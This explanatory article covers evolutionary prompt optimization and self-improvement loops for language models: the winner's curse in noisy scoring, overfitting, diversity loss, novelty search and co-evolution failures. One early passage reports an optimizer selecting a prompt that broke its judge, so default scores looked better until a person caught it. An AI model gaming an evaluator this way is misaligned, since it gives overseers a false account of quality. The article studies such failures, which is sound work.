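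People can supply true scores for only a few candidates, and evolution control can help choose which ones. In the earlier example of thirty generations of prompts, a person had to read 1,500 summaries. Reading five summaries from the prompt the judge scored highest in each generation would reduce that to 150. Errors in these top scores should also do the most harm, because selection copies the top-scoring prompts. Checking only those prompts would miss good ones that the judge scored too low, so it would be worth adding a few others at random.

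Sometimes reading the prompt is enough to show that an improvement in score is false. In an early version of Wahi's system, a mutation replaced all of a judge's scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings, so the software filled in a three out of five every time. Those threes happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program selected this prompt as the best, and a person had to catch the mistake. Wahi's later system checks for this automatically and rejects any prompt that fails, even if the language model reviewing the change approves it.

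## How much of the best prompt's score is luck?

Even with a fair evaluator and no exploits, the best score in a population usually overestimates that prompt's quality. A prompt's score on a limited set of tasks depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, and selection favours prompts that had plenty of both. The winner therefore tends to score lower on new tasks, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

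### Twenty equally good prompts

Suppose each of the 20 prompts in a population would get 60% of tasks right in the long run, and the evaluator scores each one on 24 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 24), or 10 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so it should be about 79%. Someone who started from one of these prompts could report a gain of 19 points even though no prompt had improved.

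The table gives the expected best score, in percent, for other numbers of tasks and prompts. Every prompt still has a true accuracy of 60%.

| Tasks | Best of 4 prompts | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 70 | 79 | 85 |
| 100 | 65 | 69 | 72 |
| 500 | 62 | 64 | 65 |

In practice some prompts are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is a variance of 25. On 24 tasks, luck adds a variance of 100, so only a fifth of the variation in scores reflects quality. The best of 20 prompts would score about 21 points above average but be only about 4 points better. On 500 tasks it would score about 10 points above average, and more than 8 of those points would be real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that this calculation is the breeder's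 equation, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

Rewrites of the same prompt also tend to get the same tasks right, so luck affects a comparison between them less. If a rewrite changes the outcome on one task in ten, the standard error of its gain over its parent on 24 tasks is about 6 points. It would be 14 points if the two prompts' results were independent.

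GEPA's first check uses far fewer tasks, often a batch of three. If a rewrite and its parent are each right 60% of the time, and their results are independent, the rewrite will still win about a third of the time. *AdaGEPA* also points out that a rewrite that passes this check may do no better than its parent on the full validation set, the tasks used to choose between prompts. The small batch is useful mainly for discarding bad rewrites without running many tasks.

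### Luck or over-fitting?

A prompt over-fits when its wording comes to suit the particular cases used to evolve it. Over-fitting, like luck, makes the score fall on new tasks, but the cause is the prompt's wording. In the worked example, nobody had adapted any prompt to the 24 tasks, and the winner would still have lost 19 points on new ones. A fall in the score therefore doesn't show whether the cause was luck or over-fitting. To find out, someone has to read the prompt and test whether the suspicious parts improve its score.

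*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* describes such a test. The researchers used GEPA to evolve two prompts for an agent that searches a collection of articles and writes a report with citations. They used 24 training tasks for rewriting the prompts, 24 validation tasks for choosing the winner and 500 test tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one set. Scores ran from 0 to 1. They repeated the search three times with different random seeds.

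| Run | Gain on the 24 validation tasks | Gain on the 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

All three runs produced a real improvement, but it was smaller than the validation scores indicated, by about 0.03 to 0.16. The third run scored lower than the first on the validation tasks but higher on the test.

Nearly half the words in the first run's winning prompts were answers copied from the training questions. This is over-fitting, but it doesn't explain the inflated validation score, because the validation questions were about other topics. The copied answers didn't help even on the 24 questions they came from, where the prompts gained 0.090, about the same as on the test. The original prompts had already passed the correctness check about 92% of the time on those questions, which left little to gain, and several copied answers didn't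 match the reference answers.

The researchers then removed the copied answers and kept the general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation. On 100 test tasks, this version gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompts. The difference was within the margin of error, so the copied text may have helped a little or not at all.

Luck could explain most of the exaggeration. On the test tasks, the change in score varied from task to task with a standard deviation of about 0.32, which gives a standard error of 0.065 for 24 tasks. If the six rewrites in the first run had all been equally good, luck alone would have made the best-scoring one look about 0.08 better than it was. The exaggeration averaged about 0.11 over the three runs. In the first run, about 0.03 of it came from the starting prompts, which scored 0.672 on validation and 0.702 on the test, because the low validation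 score made the gain look larger.

### Sixteen questions or 256

Hu and Tang measured how the exaggeration depends on the number of questions. In their main experiment, a Qwen model wrote up to four rewrites of its own instruction in each generation, and the program adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. The program scored instructions on the same 16, 64 or 256 questions throughout a run, and the researchers held out 600 others to measure true accuracy. The tasks were to classify questions by the kind of answer they need (TREC), classify bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on the held-out questions when the program used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it used 256.

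Most rewrites made the instruction worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task. The rarer real improvements are, the larger the share of apparent improvements that are due to luck. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 10 points and the standard error of its measured gain is also 10 points. It has about a one-in-six chance of appearing to help, in which case the program would adopt it and record a gain of about 5 points on average. *PACE* (2026) reports experiments in which 30% to 100% of the edits adopted this way brought no improvement on a much larger set of questions.

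Hu and Tang also ran GEPA with 16 validation questions. The table shows its gains in percentage points after the same number of scoring runs on each task.

| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. The exaggeration matters more when there is little left to improve. When GEPA started from its own best prompt and used 16 questions, it showed a gain of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Agrawal and colleagues measured GEPA's published gains on separate test sets, so those gains don't have this problem.

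Noisy scores did less harm to GEPA's search than to its reported progress. After a longer run on TREC, its real gain was about 19 points with either 16 or 256 validation questions. Each prompt took less work to score on 16 questions, so GEPA could build a pool of 91 prompts instead of 9, which probably made up for the less reliable scores. When the number of rewrites was fixed, the larger set did help on TREC, where the smallest Qwen model gained 24.2 points with 256 questions and 13.7 with 16. It made no clear difference on GSM8K. A small validation set can therefore be sensible for finding a prompt, even though its scores are a poor measure of how good that prompt is.

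### Scoring the survivors again

The most direct remedy is to use more tasks, but halving the standard error takes four times as many. Moving from 24 tasks to 500 would increase the number of runs needed to score 20 prompts from 480 to 10,000.

According to *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023), researchers who study evolution with noisy scores commonly re-score the parent each time they compare it with its offspring, so that one extreme error doesn't have a lasting effect. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) points out that this requires more evaluations. An algorithm with one parent and one child has to score two candidates per generation instead of one.

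Running a prompt on the same 24 tasks again averages out chance variation in the model's answers and the judge's scores, but it can't correct for an unusually favourable set of tasks. The deep-research team had the judge score each result three times. Prompts evolved this way gained 0.059 on new tasks, compared with 0.075 for prompts evolved with single scores. With only two runs of each kind, the difference may be chance, but there was no sign that the extra scoring produced better prompts. The two runs with triple scoring did agree more closely with each other than the two with single scoring.

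If every generation uses fresh tasks, a prompt can't keep its place because of an old lucky score. But the parent has to be scored on the new tasks too, and 30 generations of 24 tasks would use up 720. A bad rewrite can also still get a lucky score in its own generation. Hu and Tang show that if every rewrite is slightly harmful, a program using fresh tasks will get steadily worse while recording a gain each time it adopts one. In their three runs with fresh tasks on one problem, the final gain was no higher.

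Re-scoring can even harm the search. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) proves this for a standard test problem. The goal is to evolve a string of all ones, and the score is the number of ones before the first zero, so 11101 scores 3. Noise sometimes flips a bit just before scoring. Suppose the parent starts with 50 ones. If the algorithm re-scores it every generation, noise will eventually flip an early bit, the parent might score 4, and a much worse child can replace it. If the algorithm keeps the parent's original score, it takes this risk only once.

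Without re-scoring, the algorithm can solve long strings in a reasonable time even when noise affects half the scores, but with re-scoring it can do so only if noise is very rare. In the simplest version of the problem, with noise in half the scores and no re-scoring, Antipov and Doerr's upper limit on the expected time is only about six times the limit without noise.

This result may not carry over to prompts. In the test problem, a score that is too high does little harm, because a mutation can soon produce a string whose true score is that high. But if a prompt with a true accuracy of 60% scores 79% by luck, there may be no rewrite with a true accuracy of 79%, and a rewrite with a true accuracy of 70% would probably lose to the original. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. They saw signs of it in their runs but couldn't tell how many real improvements it blocked.

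A program can also require stronger evidence before it adopts a rewrite. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules over whole runs, and none reliably beat adopting the highest-scoring rewrite. One rule, a standard significance test, reduced the real gain on TREC by 7 to 12 points because it rejected too many good rewrites.

Checking the reported gain separately did work. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and one from late in the search on 64 questions that were not used in selection. This took 128 runs, a tenth as many as the search, and the reported gain was no longer exaggerated on average. Its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. A check of this size can detect a false gain of 20 points, but confirming a real gain of 3 would take a few hundred questions.

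### When gains held on unseen tasks

Giummarra and colleagues compared GEPA with SkillOpt on two models they ran on their own computers. SkillOpt evolves a document of advice, called a skill, that the model reads before each task. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if the score rises on a set of selection tasks.

They also estimated how large a gain luck could produce. They took the task-by-task differences between each winner and its starting version, shifted them to average zero, and flipped their signs at random. They repeated this for as many versions as the program had compared, and kept the best result. The "luck" column below gives the gain that only one in twenty of these simulations exceeded. The figures are all for DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points out of 100.

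| Method and task | Versions compared | Selection tasks | Gain on selection tasks | Luck | Gain on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 0.8 | 9.1 | −6.2 |

The GEPA rows use a combined score that also rewards correct formatting, so the 4.4 differs from the 5.6-point rise in accuracy given earlier. On MATH-500, both methods gained 6.0 points on their selection tasks. GEPA compared three versions on 100 tasks, where luck alone would usually produce a smaller gain, and most of its gain carried over to other tasks. SkillOpt compared 20 versions on 50 tasks, where luck alone would produce a gain that large about half the time, and almost none of its gain carried over.

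Luck can't explain why SkillOpt made DeepSeek so much worse on HotpotQA. The one edit it accepted added an instruction to include qualifying details, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". This suited a few of the selection tasks, but on the unseen tasks answers tended to be longer than the reference answers, and the average score fell. SkillOpt's mathematics skill also contained facts useful for particular training problems, including one about distances in a regular octahedron. GEPA's instructions about the form of the answer, by contrast, can help with any mathematics problem.

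The largest reversal came from the other model, Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt raised its HotpotQA score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the selection tasks but lowered it by 3.2 points on unseen ones. The one-line starting prompt scored 82 on the unseen tasks, so much of the apparent gain may have come from an unusually low starting score on the selection tasks.

A much larger validation set gave more dependable results in Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*. They used GEPA to evolve prompts for deciding whether a medical text contains an error, with 574 texts for validation. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 81.6% on unseen texts of the same kind, drawn from examination questions, and from 57.6% to 72.9% on real notes from University of Washington hospitals. The two smallest models stayed close to 50% on both sets, so a large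 validation set did not guarantee an improvement.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested how often the agent a search selects is really better than the one it started from. They ran 16 selected agents, evolved by four methods including GEPA, eight times each on every task. Eleven had a higher average success rate overall than the agent they started from, and ten did on the test tasks, which the search had not used. Of the four that GEPA evolved, two improved overall and one improved on the test tasks.

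### What to ask about a reported gain

If the tasks behind the reported score also helped to choose the prompt, how much of the score is luck depends on how many tasks there were and how many prompts competed. Among 20 prompts that each truly succeed 60% of the time, the best would typically score about 79% on 24 tasks by luck alone. The same rise on 500 tasks would be almost entirely real.

A convincing report gives scores for the starting prompt and the winner on the same unseen tasks, with a margin of error for the difference. If people will use the prompt on new topics, those tasks should include topics outside the training set. The deep-research prompts gained 0.112 on new questions about their training topics but 0.079 on other topics, although the first figure comes from just 96 questions.

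The number of times the researchers ran the whole search also matters. One good test result can show that a particular prompt is better, but it is little evidence of what another search would find. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the score of one winning prompt from the performance to expect from repeating the tuning procedure and using whatever prompt it returns. Someone deciding whether to adopt a published prompt needs its score on fresh tasks, while someone deciding whether to run the method on their own problem needs the procedure's expected performance.

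Researchers should also report every run. If they repeat the search ten times and publish only the prompt with the best test score, they have used the test tasks for selection. Even with 500 tasks, the best of ten prompts that each have a true accuracy of 60% would score about 63%.

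## Why do populations lose their variety?

A prompt that wins by luck becomes a parent just as a good one does. If it survives, its copies and close variants soon fill the population, and anything found only in the losing prompts is lost. Accurate scores don't prevent this loss, because selection removes variety even when it always picks the better prompt.

### From one in twenty to four in five

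Suppose a program fills each new generation by drawing two candidates at random and copying the better one, over and over, with no mutation or crossover. Let p be the best type's share of the population. A draw copies the best type unless both picks miss it, and the chance of that is (1 − p)². The best type's expected share in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 2p − p². If it starts as one member in twenty, its share grows like this:

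| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best type's share (%) | 5 | 10 | 19 | 34 | 56 | 81 | 96 | 99.9 |

Goldberg and Deb derived this rule in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* and introduced a measure called takeover time, which Rudolph defines as the expected number of generations until copies of a single best candidate make up the whole population. For a population of n, with s candidates in each draw, it is roughly (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s generations. When candidates are drawn in pairs, takeover takes about 13 generations for a population of 1,000 and 24 for a population of a million, so a population a thousand times larger takes less than twice as long. Drawing eight candidates instead of two cuts the takeover time to a third.

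The program checks only which prompt has the higher score, so the size of the lead makes no difference. A prompt that scores 47.1 replaces one that scores 47.0 as quickly as it would replace one that scores 20.

The summarization example at the start used a harsher rule, which replaced the worst prompt with an offspring of the best. Genitor, a genetic algorithm from 1989, similarly favours high-ranking parents and always removes the worst candidate. Goldberg and Deb calculated that a rare best type in Genitor can multiply about sevenfold in the time it takes to make one population's worth of offspring, whereas drawing pairs only doubles it. They suspected that this rapid growth was why Genitor's developer had turned to large populations, or several populations at once.

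These figures are averages, and a small population can also lose its best member by chance. The best of twenty candidates has about a one-in-eight chance of being missed in all twenty draws of the first generation. In *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) treat these random changes, known as genetic drift or selection noise, as a property of the selection method.

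### When the leader isn't good enough

A quick takeover by the leading type saves time if that type is the best the search could reach, but early in a run it rarely is. Premature convergence means that the population becomes nearly uniform while better solutions are still within reach. Crossover then stops helping because two near-identical parents have nothing to exchange, and only mutation can restore the lost variety.

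Some of those losses are accidents. Goldberg and Deb note that a useful part with a small effect on the score can vanish because the candidates that carried it were poor in other ways or unlucky. Mutation can restore one missing part fairly soon, but the wait grows exponentially with the number of parts that must be restored at once. If mutation flips each bit with a chance of one in a hundred, it takes about a hundred tries to restore a particular bit and about a million to restore three at once. A language model can rewrite a whole paragraph in one step, which should shorten the wait if it proposes the missing paragraph.

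Goldberg and Deb suggest starting with weak selection and strengthening it gradually, or keeping candidates in separate groups that don't compete with each other. Weak selection gives a promising candidate more time, but that may not be enough if the candidates that lead to a good solution score badly for many generations.

### The skull nobody was looking for

Researchers call a problem deceptive when following higher scores leads away from the solution, because the path to it runs through candidates that score poorly. Some of the clearest evidence of this comes from Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures like Dawkins's biomorphs. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes the site as a community whose members can continue evolving one another's images. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports that after seven years it had almost 10,000 images from more than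 1,000 users.

Each picture comes from a small network that calculates the brightness of every point from its position. A user picks the pictures they like from a set of 15, and the program mutates the networks that made them, sometimes adding a new part. One line of pictures led to a convincing skull after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who picked them weren't trying to make a skull.

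Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to re-evolve six of Picbreeder's images. They used the same software but replaced the users with a score for how closely a picture matched the target in pixel brightness and in the changes between neighbouring pixels. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and allowed 30,000 generations. The names in the table are their labels for the images.

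| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The successful runs also produced more complicated networks. Re-evolved crescents had 26 connections on average, compared with seven in the original. Woolley and Stanley think this is because the score rewarded each small patch that resembled the target, so evolution added a bit of network for each patch and never found the simple overall structure.

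A better measure of resemblance probably wouldn't have helped. When the researchers supplied the right network structure for the simplest image and had evolution tune only its five connections, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, so the score worked well enough close to the target. The problem was further from the target. For about seven generations, the ancestors of the original eye looked nothing like an eye, and a more accurate measure would have given them even lower scores.

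The experiment is a fair test of the software, which had already produced all six images, but a less fair test of whether targets are a bad idea. Woolley and Stanley chose the six after users had found them, and they say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. Their results show that a picture's resemblance to a skull is a poor guide to whether it will lead to one, but not that a search without a target would produce a skull if someone needed one.

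### Rewarding whatever is new

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The ordinary score measured how close the robot finished to the goal. The alternative, novelty search, scored a robot by how far it finished from where others had finished. The program averaged the squared distances to the nearest finishing points in the current population and in a record of earlier, unusual robots. If the three nearest points were 1, 2 and 4 units away, for example, the robot would score (1 + 4 + 16) / 3, or 7. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only so that it could stop the run.

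In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, dead ends led close to the goal, so robots that got stuck in them scored well for closeness. Lehman and Stanley also tried selecting robots at random.

| Score used for selection | Medium maze, solved out of 40 runs | Hard maze, solved out of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| None (random selection) | 21 | 4 |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for finishing close to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. Novelty search, which rewards robots for finishing somewhere new, solved the maze after about 35,000 trials on average, while the other runs were allowed up to 250,000. Once robots had finished in all the places that were easy to reach, a new robot could score well only by getting around a wall, and eventually one reached the goal.

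Novelty search depended heavily on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, a robot could score well for novelty by wandering into the empty space outside in a slightly new direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 when selecting for closeness to the goal. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, Cuccu and Gomez (2011) found the same weakness in another task with a much larger space of solutions, where selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for ordinary fitness. They also found that using novelty to keep a fitness-based search varied could improve it.

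Someone also has to decide what counts as different. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* points out that choosing how to describe behaviour takes prior knowledge of the task. A finishing position is a sensible choice for a maze, but the equivalent for a set of mathematics problems is harder to name.

One reply to the first objection is to reward quality as well, but only among similar candidates, as MAP-Elites does in DéjàQ's archive. For example, a slow walking creature with an unusual body could survive if it were faster than others built like it, even if creatures of another shape were faster. The designer still has to decide which candidates count as similar.

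### Choosing parents task by task

GEPA never drops a prompt from its pool, but the search can still lose variety if it always breeds from the same one. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 8B by changing only the rule for choosing parents. One version always used the prompt with the best average, another kept the best four, and GEPA's own rule favoured prompts that led on individual tasks. The table gives scores out of 100 on the test questions.

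| Choice of parent | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts, no evolution | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Best average | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Best four | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Leaders on individual tasks | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions. In HoVer, the model checks claims against documents, and in PUPA, it must get help from another model without revealing private information. GEPA's rule improved scores by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, about twice the gain from either alternative.

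Agrawal and colleagues show one search that always rewrote the prompt with the best average score. It found a better prompt immediately, then used the rest of its budget on rewrites that didn't improve on that prompt. Keeping the top four prompts was no better overall, perhaps because they were often rewrites of each other. GEPA's rule can also choose a prompt with a poor average to rewrite, which may help on a deceptive problem.

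### A challenger stuck on polynomials

R-Zero keeps no pool of old questions, so its variety depends entirely on what its challenger tends to write. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) measured how that changed with training. Mishra used an embedding model, which gives texts on similar subjects similar lists of numbers, to convert about 12,500 problems from the training part of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. A clustering program sorted the problems into 128 regions, and Mishra then placed each challenger's questions in their nearest regions.

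| Challenger | Regions used, out of 128 | Share of questions in the ten fullest regions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 80% |
| Prism | 107 | 42% |

Training made R-Zero's challenger less varied than the model it started from. A single region held 951 of its questions, nearly 50 times the average. Almost all of them asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial, such as xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1, divisible by another, such as x² + x + 1 or x⁴ + 1. One of Mishra's examples asks for an n that makes xⁿ + 1 divisible by x² + x + 1, though no such n exists.

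These questions share most of their words, so R-Zero's repetition penalty should have applied to many of them when they appeared in the same batch, but it doesn't compare questions with those from earlier batches.

Prism, Mishra's modified version of R-Zero, keeps a running count. It multiplies a score for difficulty by a bonus for rarely visited regions:

reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × e^(−v))

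Here v is the number of recent questions in the region divided by the average for all regions. A question's difficulty score is multiplied by 6 in an empty region, by about 2.8 in a region with an average count, and by barely more than 1 in a very crowded region. The difficulty score is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree and is zero below 50% or above 90%, so a question outside that range scores zero however unusual it is. The question counts carry over from one round to the next and fade slowly. Prism also starts each new challenger from the latest solver instead of the previous challenger.

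Starting from the same 4-billion-weight model, Prism beat Mishra's own run of R-Zero on all seven mathematics tests, by an average of 2.6 points. The largest gain was on AMC, a set of high-school competition problems, where Prism scored 61.3% and R-Zero 57.3%. On each of the two AIME tests, Prism gained just over three points, or about one problem out of 30.

Mishra tested the two changes separately on MATH-500. R-Zero scored 79.6%, the new reward alone 80.5%, the new starting point alone 79.1%, and both together 81.0%. On 500 questions, the gain from the new reward alone is about four more correct answers. The strength of the bonus mattered at least as much. With both changes, replacing the 5 in the formula with 1, 3 or 8 gave 78.3%, 79.8% and 78.8%, so two of the four strengths did worse than R-Zero. Mishra suggests that a strong bonus makes the challenger pursue obscure regions at the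 expense of good questions. The 81.0% is also the best of four scores, and reporting the best of several scores tends to overstate a gain.

The regions come from MATH, an existing collection of problems, and never change, so Prism can't reward a type of problem that MATH lacks or one that combines skills from two regions. Mishra also measured variety with the same regions that the reward used, so Prism would score well if training worked at all. A different embedding model would give a more independent check.

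### Blocking words at random

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) kept R-Zero's questions varied without defining any regions. Before each batch, their program blocks a random 15% or 25% of the challenger's vocabulary, apart from the symbols it needs for formatting. The challenger has to write its questions with the remaining words and word fragments. The blocked set changes every time, so no fixed phrase is always available. The program does this both during the challenger's training and when the challenger writes questions for the solver.

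The experiments ran for five rounds with models of 4 and 8 billion weights. They measured variety by how much wording the questions shared and by the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. They also measured the share of questions unlike any from earlier rounds, and how much learnable structure the questions held.

Without vocabulary blocking, most of the collapse happened between the first and second rounds. The measure of shared wording stayed flat throughout, so it did not detect the collapse. Li, He and colleagues call this mixture of varied wording and repeated content a diversity illusion. With 25% of the vocabulary blocked, the questions shared about half as much wording, the Vendi score was about 15 kinds higher, and the share of new questions was 1.5 to 2 times as large. The larger challenger used 52% more distinct words and fragments overall,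 although a quarter of the vocabulary was blocked at any moment.

The effect on the solver depended on its size. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, over three runs.

| Vocabulary blocked | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.9, so ordinary R-Zero hardly improved it in this experiment. Blocking also failed when the challenger was larger than the solver, lowering the average by 1.4 points.

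### Did variety cause the better results?

In all these experiments, the better results came with more variety, but none changed variety alone. GEPA's comparison comes closest because it isolates the selection rule, which shows that the rule caused the higher scores. But the rule changes which strengths get passed on as well as how varied the parents are. Prism's reward changed the preferred difficulty along with the variety, since R-Zero targets agreement among half the answers and Prism targets three-quarters. Mishra says only that wider coverage is "associated with" stronger results.

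Dineen and colleagues also tested the questions outside the loop. They took the final questions from the 8-billion-parameter runs with and without blocking, and kept those where GPT-5 mini's answer matched the stored one. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on questions written with blocking averaged 41.3 on seven tests, compared with 38.2 for the one trained on questions written without it. This is good evidence that the questions themselves were better, because the fresh models had played no part in producing them and both sets had checked answers. Most of the gain came from two tests.

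Blocking may have improved the questions without making them more varied, though, because it also made them longer and put more numbers in them. In one example from ordinary R-Zero, Sarah bakes 60 cookies on five trays that hold 12 each, and the solver has to work out how many batches she needs. In a similar question written with blocking, half of her 120 cookies are sugar cookies, four-fifths of the rest are oat cakes, and the solver has to work out how many granola bars are left. The second question takes more steps, so a model might learn more from it even in a set of similar questions. At the end of the 8-billion-parameter runs, 17.6% of the questions written with blocking were of suitable difficulty, compared with 6.4% without it. A direct test would compare two sets of questions that differ only in variety and match in length, difficulty, correctness and number.

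Some results also count against a simple link between variety and learning. Two other methods, which slow the narrowing of the challenger's word choices during training, raised the average for the 8-billion-parameter models to about 41.5 but barely changed the length and numerical content of the questions. With the 4-billion-parameter models, blocking a quarter of the vocabulary increased variety on every measure but lowered the solver's average by nearly two points.

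## What goes wrong when the prompts and the model change together?

In R-Zero, the solver's answers determine which questions score well. The solver then trains on those questions, which changes its answers and therefore which questions score well next. Researchers call this co-evolution, because each side's score depends on the other side, which is also changing. It also happens in DéjàQ, where a problem's learnability depends on the model training on it. Evolutionary researchers have used co-evolution deliberately since about 1990. It solves some of the problems of fixed tests, but it can also fail in ways that don't show up in the scores.

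### Tests that evolve

The best-known early success is Hillis's 1990 work on sorting networks, which Cartlidge describes in *Rules of Engagement* (2004). A sorting network is a fixed series of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort any list with as few comparisons as possible.

A sorting network for three numbers might compare the first and second, then the second and third. It sorts four of the six possible orders, including 3, 1, 2. It fails when the smallest number comes last, because that number can move only one place. Comparing the first and second again at the end fixes this.

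Hillis evolved networks to sort sixteen numbers. The best known network, designed by a person, used 60 comparisons. When Hillis tested candidates on random lists, the best evolved network needed 64, partly because most networks could soon sort most of the lists, so the tests hardly distinguished between the networks. Hillis then evolved the lists as well, giving high scores to lists that the networks failed to sort. In the three-number example, this would fill the test population with lists that end in their smallest number. With evolved lists, the best network for sixteen numbers needed only 61 comparisons.

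Cartlidge explains the advantage with tennis. If a fixed set of opponents are all right-handed, a player can beat them by exploiting this without becoming good at tennis in general. If the opponents evolve too, those with an obvious weakness lose and disappear. The simulated agents that ate every second object exploited a weakness of this kind. The sequences of food and poison would probably have soon stopped alternating if they had been evolving against the agents.

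Later results were mixed. Simple co-evolution produced successful backgammon strategies, but Cartlidge reports that researchers attribute this partly to the game itself, especially its dice and the way a game can turn around. Results in other games were less impressive.

### Four failures

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, used simple number games to study how co-evolution fails. One difficulty is that player A can beat B and B can beat C, while C beats A. Suppose each player is a pair of numbers, with A as (1, 6), B as (4, 5) and C as (2, 4). Two players compare only the position where their numbers are closer, and the higher number wins.

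| Contest | Gap in first number | Gap in second number | Number compared | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 1 | Second | A |
| B against C | 2 | 1 | Second | B |
| C against A | 1 | 2 | First | C |

A population of Cs will give way to B, then to A, then to C again. In this pattern, called cycling, every newcomer beats the player it replaces, yet the population ends up where it started. The totals run 6, 9, 7, 6, so if the designer wanted a high total, the population finds the best player, B, and then replaces it with a worse one. In *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, Bucci and Pollack showed that a large class of co-evolution problems closely resembles these number games.

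Forgetting happens when the other side stops testing a skill. If every opponent tests only the first number for a while, a player with (5, 1) scores as well as one with (5, 5). Mutations that lower the second number don't reduce the score, so they build up. When opponents that test the second number return, they win easily, and the population has to learn the skill again.

A third failure, disengagement, happens when one side becomes so strong that the other gets no useful signal. If every test defeats every candidate, all the candidates score zero and selection picks among them at random. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, warn that a nearly perfect population is then likely to get worse. One of their tasks was to evolve strings of ones. If a string of 100 bits has 90 ones, a random flip removes a one nine times out of ten, and random selection does not favor the undamaged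 strings.

Cartlidge and Bullock call the tests parasites and propose reducing their virulence, so that a parasite scores best by beating many of its opponents but not all. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) describes a version that adjusts virulence during the run. This version worked on sorting networks and mazes. Learnability and R-Zero's reward are similar in that a problem that always defeats the model gets no reward.

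The last failure is a score that rises without real progress. Suppose a solver gets 50% of the questions right in the first round and 70% in the fifth. The solver may have improved, or the questions may have become easier. A score that stays at 50% is just as ambiguous, because both sides may have improved equally. Cartlidge therefore considers the usual graph of scores over time unreliable for co-evolution. One alternative is to test the latest members of one population against earlier generations of the other. Cartlidge found that this can also be ambiguous and recommends using it with other measures.

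### R-Zero's rise and fall

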